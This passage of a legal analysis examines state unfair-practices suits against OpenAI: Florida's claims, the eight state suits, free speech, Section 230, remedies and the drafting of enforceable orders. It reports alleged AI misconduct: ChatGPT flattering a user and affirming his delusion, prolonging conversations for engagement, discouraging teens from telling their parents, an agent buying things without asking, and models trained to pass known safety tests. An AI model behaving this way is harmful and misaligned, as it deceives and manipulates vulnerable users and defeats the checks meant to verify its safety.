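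Florida pleads all three elements of the federal test, but in a single sentence that quotes an earlier Florida decision. The supporting facts appear earlier in the complaint, and the state rarely says which element they support.

| Element | What Florida asserts | Most useful facts alleged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | Deaths, mental illness, financial loss, addiction and cognitive decline | A Texas teenager died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom and Xanax | Proof that ChatGPT caused the deaths |
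| Reasonable avoidability | OpenAI made no effort to tell the public of the dangers | A user repeatedly asked whether his delusion was real, and ChatGPT said it was | OpenAI's notices, parental controls and referrals to crisis services |
| Countervailing benefits | The dangers outweigh any benefit of using ChatGPT | OpenAI cut months of tests on GPT-4o to one week to launch before Google | The comparison puts the benefits of the whole product on the scale |

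#### Injury

The alleged deaths would be substantial injuries, but some of the other evidence is weaker than Florida suggests. The state says a study by broadcasters found errors in about 45% of chatbot answers on world events, but that figure, from the EBU's research, also counts problems such as bad links. Florida also cites the MIT and OpenAI study to link heavy use with loneliness, but that study could not show which caused the other.

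Florida's allegations of cognitive decline, like any claim about lost skill, are hard to tie to a concrete injury. In one of the studies Florida cites, people who wrote essays with an AI tool showed weaker brain activity and often could not remember what they had just written. This finding is evidence about learning, but it does not show that any Floridian lost a job or failed an exam.

#### Avoidability

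Florida gives essentially one reason why people could not avoid the harm: "Defendants take no effort to make the public aware of them." OpenAI can answer by pointing to the notice under ChatGPT's text box. Florida would then have to explain why a general notice was not enough, which it does not do in its unfairness count.

A stronger example in the complaint is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and came to believe after weeks of conversation that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern encryption. When he asked ChatGPT whether it was role-playing, it told him that it was not and that he was "deep in the woods of something real". A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Brooks questioned the answer, as a warning is meant to make users do, and ChatGPT reassured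 him. He also lost money on a subscription, which he bought because ChatGPT told him he needed one to develop the theory.

Bystanders had even less chance to protect themselves. Florida alleges that the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025 asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how to operate his pistol. Reading ChatGPT's terms would not have protected the victims. OpenAI would argue that the gunman caused their deaths, and Florida would have to show that such an attack was a predictable result of something OpenAI did.

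#### Benefits

The sentence Florida quotes refers to benefits that the company's practices produce, a limit that Congress left out of Section 5(n). OpenAI would therefore have more trouble in a Florida case than in a Commission case arguing that a court should count the benefits of the whole product.

Florida mostly compares ChatGPT's dangers with its benefits, which is the comparison OpenAI would choose. The state could make a narrower comparison by looking at the timing of the GPT-4o launch. It alleges that OpenAI moved the release to the day before a Google launch and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for tests. If so, the decision benefited users only by giving them the new model some weeks or months earlier.

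#### The children's privacy count

A separate unfairness count rests on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires parental consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. In Florida, breaking a law against unfair practices is itself a violation of the state act, so this count depends less on whether a court thinks consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm. The difficulty is proving knowledge, because the federal law applies to a service not directed to children only if the company actually knows it is collecting a child's data. Florida infers that knowledge largely from news reports that children use ChatGPT, but those reports do not identify any particular account as a child's.

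#### The case since June

OpenAI moved the suit to federal court. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, holding that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state claims even though they relied on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as still under deliberation.

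### The eight state suits and the 42-state inquiry

Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or the authorities.

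OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said that users under 18 need a parent's permission, that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT to learn, find information or build skills, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

The average is weak evidence about the teenagers the states are worried about. If 99% of teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and 1% used it for five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes. The figures would be more useful as evidence of benefits, since they show what most teenagers would lose if a court barred minors from ChatGPT altogether.

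A larger group of states has investigated without suing. On 12 June, 42 attorneys general, led by New York, served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*, it covers advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, minors, sycophancy and safety policies. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). Alabama opened its own investigation in August, after OpenAI's tests led to hacking. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

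### The same conduct under different state tests

Two states could prove identical facts about ChatGPT and get different results, because their legislatures and courts define the violation differently.

| State | Test for conduct that is not deceptive | Effect on a case about an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Substantial, unavoidable injury that the practice's benefits do not outweigh | Close to the federal test, so OpenAI can rely on its warnings |
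| Montana | Offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious | The state can argue that exploiting lonely users is oppressive |
| Kansas and Arkansas | Unconscionable conduct | The state can emphasize users who could not protect their own interests |
| Florida | Courts have used both the older criteria and the three-part test | The state pleads both |

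The woman in the earlier example who became dependent on a companion app but suffered no other loss would have a weak case in Iowa, as she would under Section 5. In Montana, the attorney general could argue that programming a character to plead with her at bedtime is unscrupulous, even if she can't document an injury. Kansas courts deciding whether conduct is unconscionable consider, among other factors, whether the seller took advantage of a customer's inability to look after their own interests. This factor would help a case about a user in a manic episode more than one about a healthy adult.

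The choice of test matters even within one state. Florida accuses OpenAI of practices that are "deeply immoral and unethical", language the Commission abandoned in 1980. But for the three elements it quotes *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond*, a decision that could help OpenAI. Porsche owners had sued because thieves kept stealing their headlights. The appeals court would not let them sue as a class, partly because owners who already knew about the thefts could have avoided the loss by not buying the car. OpenAI could make the same argument about users who had read about ChatGPT's mistakes.

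New York, which leads the 42-state inquiry, could act only against deception under its main consumer statute until February 2026. The legislature then gave the attorney general power to act against unfair practices too, with a definition modeled on the federal test. If the 42 states sue together, they may prefer deception claims, because their tests for deception vary less than their tests for unfairness.

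### Free speech

AI companies argue that an assistant's answers are speech, so the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish companies for them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025, early in the case, that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model qualify. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. She also treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

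The ruling has limited force because Conway left the question open for later in the case, and the settlement in January 2026 meant that no appeals court reviewed it. OpenAI is now making a similar defense in federal court in Florida, where it has asked a judge to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. It argues that it is not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow of one victim has replied that OpenAI cannot shield its conduct with the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

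OpenAI's best precedent may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. But Putnam had not written the encyclopedia, whereas OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An assistant is more like a chart when it calculates a child's dose from the child's weight than when it discusses the history of medicine.

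The strength of the defense depends on what the government tries to forbid:

- False advertising has no First Amendment protection, so deception cases face little risk.
- An order to ask before spending a user's money regulates a transaction and hardly touches speech.
- Courts usually allow the government to require short factual disclosures in commerce, such as a warning that states a model's error rate on medicine doses.
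- A ban on true information about firearms, or on an assistant's use of the word "I", would regulate content directly and face the most serious challenge.

Section 5 cases about hidden test results or weak safeguards are therefore safer than cases about what an assistant may discuss.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from liability as publishers of information "provided by another information content provider", so a social network is generally not liable for a user's post. OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses in *Raine*.

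The protection does not cover a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. An assistant's answer is usually new text that no user or website wrote, so the company has a weak claim to immunity. It could argue that the substance came from the user's prompt and the people who wrote the training data. That argument would be stronger for an assistant that quotes a web page word for word than for one that invents a drug dose.

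The Commission has already defeated a Section 230 defense in an unfairness case. Accusearch ran a website that sold people's private telephone records, which it obtained from outside researchers. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit held that the company was not immune because it had solicited and paid for the records, and had thereby helped develop the unlawful content. An AI developer contributes more than Accusearch did, since it trains the system that writes the answer. Section 230 may not apply at all to charges about conduct other than publishing, such as inadequate testing or a purchase made without permission.

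### Fair notice

A company can also object that nobody told it what the law required. The Third Circuit rejected this defense in *Wyndham*, holding that the company was entitled only to notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, not to a list of approved security measures.

Since then, AI companies have had considerable warning about some dangers. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand stronger safeguards for chatbots. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) says the group pointed to numerous incidents of harm, particularly to vulnerable people. A company that received the letter could not easily claim it had never considered the risk.

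But the letter did not have the force of law, and a company can know about a danger without knowing how much protection is enough. The Commission's reversal in *Rytr* also makes its past complaints a less reliable guide. The defense would be strongest against a charge of inadequate testing, for example if a company ran 500 safety tests and the state says it should have run 5,000.

### Money

The Supreme Court removed the Commission's main way to get refunds for consumers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies had made more than five million payday loans on misleading terms, and a lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The Court unanimously overturned the order, holding that the "permanent injunction" authorized by Section 13(b) of the FTC Act can stop future conduct but cannot require repayment to past victims.

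The Commission can still seek refunds under Section 19. If the company broke a specific rule, the Commission can sue for them directly. If it violated only Section 5, the Commission must first win a cease-and-desist order and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

That second requirement is easier to meet in a case about a scam than in one about a careless release. Hiding test results about children's doses might meet it, but skimping on tests probably would not. The Commission could therefore prove every element of its case while the parents of a poisoned child received nothing. Part of the explanation for NGL Labs' payment is that the complaint also alleged violations of a federal law on online subscriptions, and violating that law carries the same remedies as violating a Commission rule.

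States have more leverage than the FTC. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including those where the company should have known its conduct was unfair. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court found one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. OpenAI would dispute both the number of children and the method of counting, but the possible penalty gives it a reason to settle that a first federal unfairness case does not.

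### Writing an order that a court can enforce

After *LabMD*, an order that tells a company to be reasonably safe is unlikely to survive a challenge. Florida's requests for a temporary injunction, as described in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), vary widely in how precisely they specify the conduct.

| Florida's request | Difficulty | A more enforceable version |
|---|---|---|
| Develop no new models without independent safety guardrails | Which guardrails, and who decides whether they work? | Release no new model in Florida until a named assessor has run a listed test and the model has passed |
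| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy | It largely repeats the existing law | Advertise no health use without a published error rate from the past six months |
| Stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Any helpful follow-up question prolongs a conversation | When a user says goodbye, do not ask a question or ask the user to stay |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent | How will the company know a user's age? | When a user states an age under 13, stop collecting data until a parent consents |

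A company could obey a narrower rule, such as the goodbye rule, and still find other ways to hold a user's attention. But a judge could read a transcript and decide whether the company had broken the rule, as a penalty requires.

An order about an assistant also has to allow for chance, because the same model can answer a question well once and badly the next time. An order that forbade every bad answer would be impossible to obey. The order could instead require, for example, a test of 1,000 prompts about children's medicine doses and permit no more than five dangerous answers.

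- A model that gives dangerous answers 0.5% of the time would produce five on average, but would exceed the limit in about 38% of tests.
- To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a true rate of about 0.26%.

The order should state the number of prompts, the number of failures allowed and whether the company may repeat the test. Otherwise, the company could rerun the test until the model passed by chance.

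The grading rule also needs care, because the experts who reviewed ChatGPT's mental health conversations for OpenAI often disagreed about whether a response was acceptable. Graders have less to argue about if the rule requires the assistant to give a dose within the range on the package, or to provide a crisis line's number, than if it requires appropriate empathy.

A company that knows the exact prompts can also train its model to pass the test without making the model safer. The order can state the test's subject and grading rule publicly, while an outside assessor keeps the prompts secret and replaces them for each test. Because Commission orders often last twenty years, the order should let either side ask for a new test when the old one no longer fits the product.

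### Suits now or legislation first

The best reason to sue now is that the law already applies. A state can act against a company that conceals a danger from its customers, even if legislators did not foresee chatbots. Lawsuits can also produce evidence that could help legislators write better rules, since a company may have to hand over test results, complaints and messages between executives. And a settlement with one company can influence others. After Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its platforms, it urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, Levy reports.

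OpenAI's spokesperson said it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it has some merit. If an order made only ChatGPT check ages, teenagers could switch to a less careful competitor. Nine state suits could also end in nine different orders, and one model may not be able to satisfy all of them without becoming worse for users everywhere.

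Legislators are also better placed than judges to make some of the decisions, such as how many medical questions a developer must test, how reliable an age check must be and how much privacy adults should give up for it. A judge would have to decide after an injury, using evidence from two opposing sides about one company. A legislature can consult doctors and smaller developers, set a date for compliance and change the requirements later.

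However, people can be hurt before a statute takes effect, and the statute may fit only the products that existed when legislators wrote it. The objection about choosing standards is also much weaker in some cases. Nobody needs a new statute to decide that a company should tell parents about a tenfold dosing error it has already found, or fix an agent that buys things without asking after saying it would ask. Requiring minimum tests from every developer or age checks for every user is harder to justify through a suit against one company.

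The Commission could take a middle course by writing a rule, as it did in 1984 with the Credit Practices Rule. A rule would bind the whole industry, give fair notice and let the Commission seek refunds and penalties again. But the Commission would first have to show that the unfair practice is prevalent and hold hearings, which can take years. Courts would probably also look closely at how any rule about an assistant's answers affects speech.
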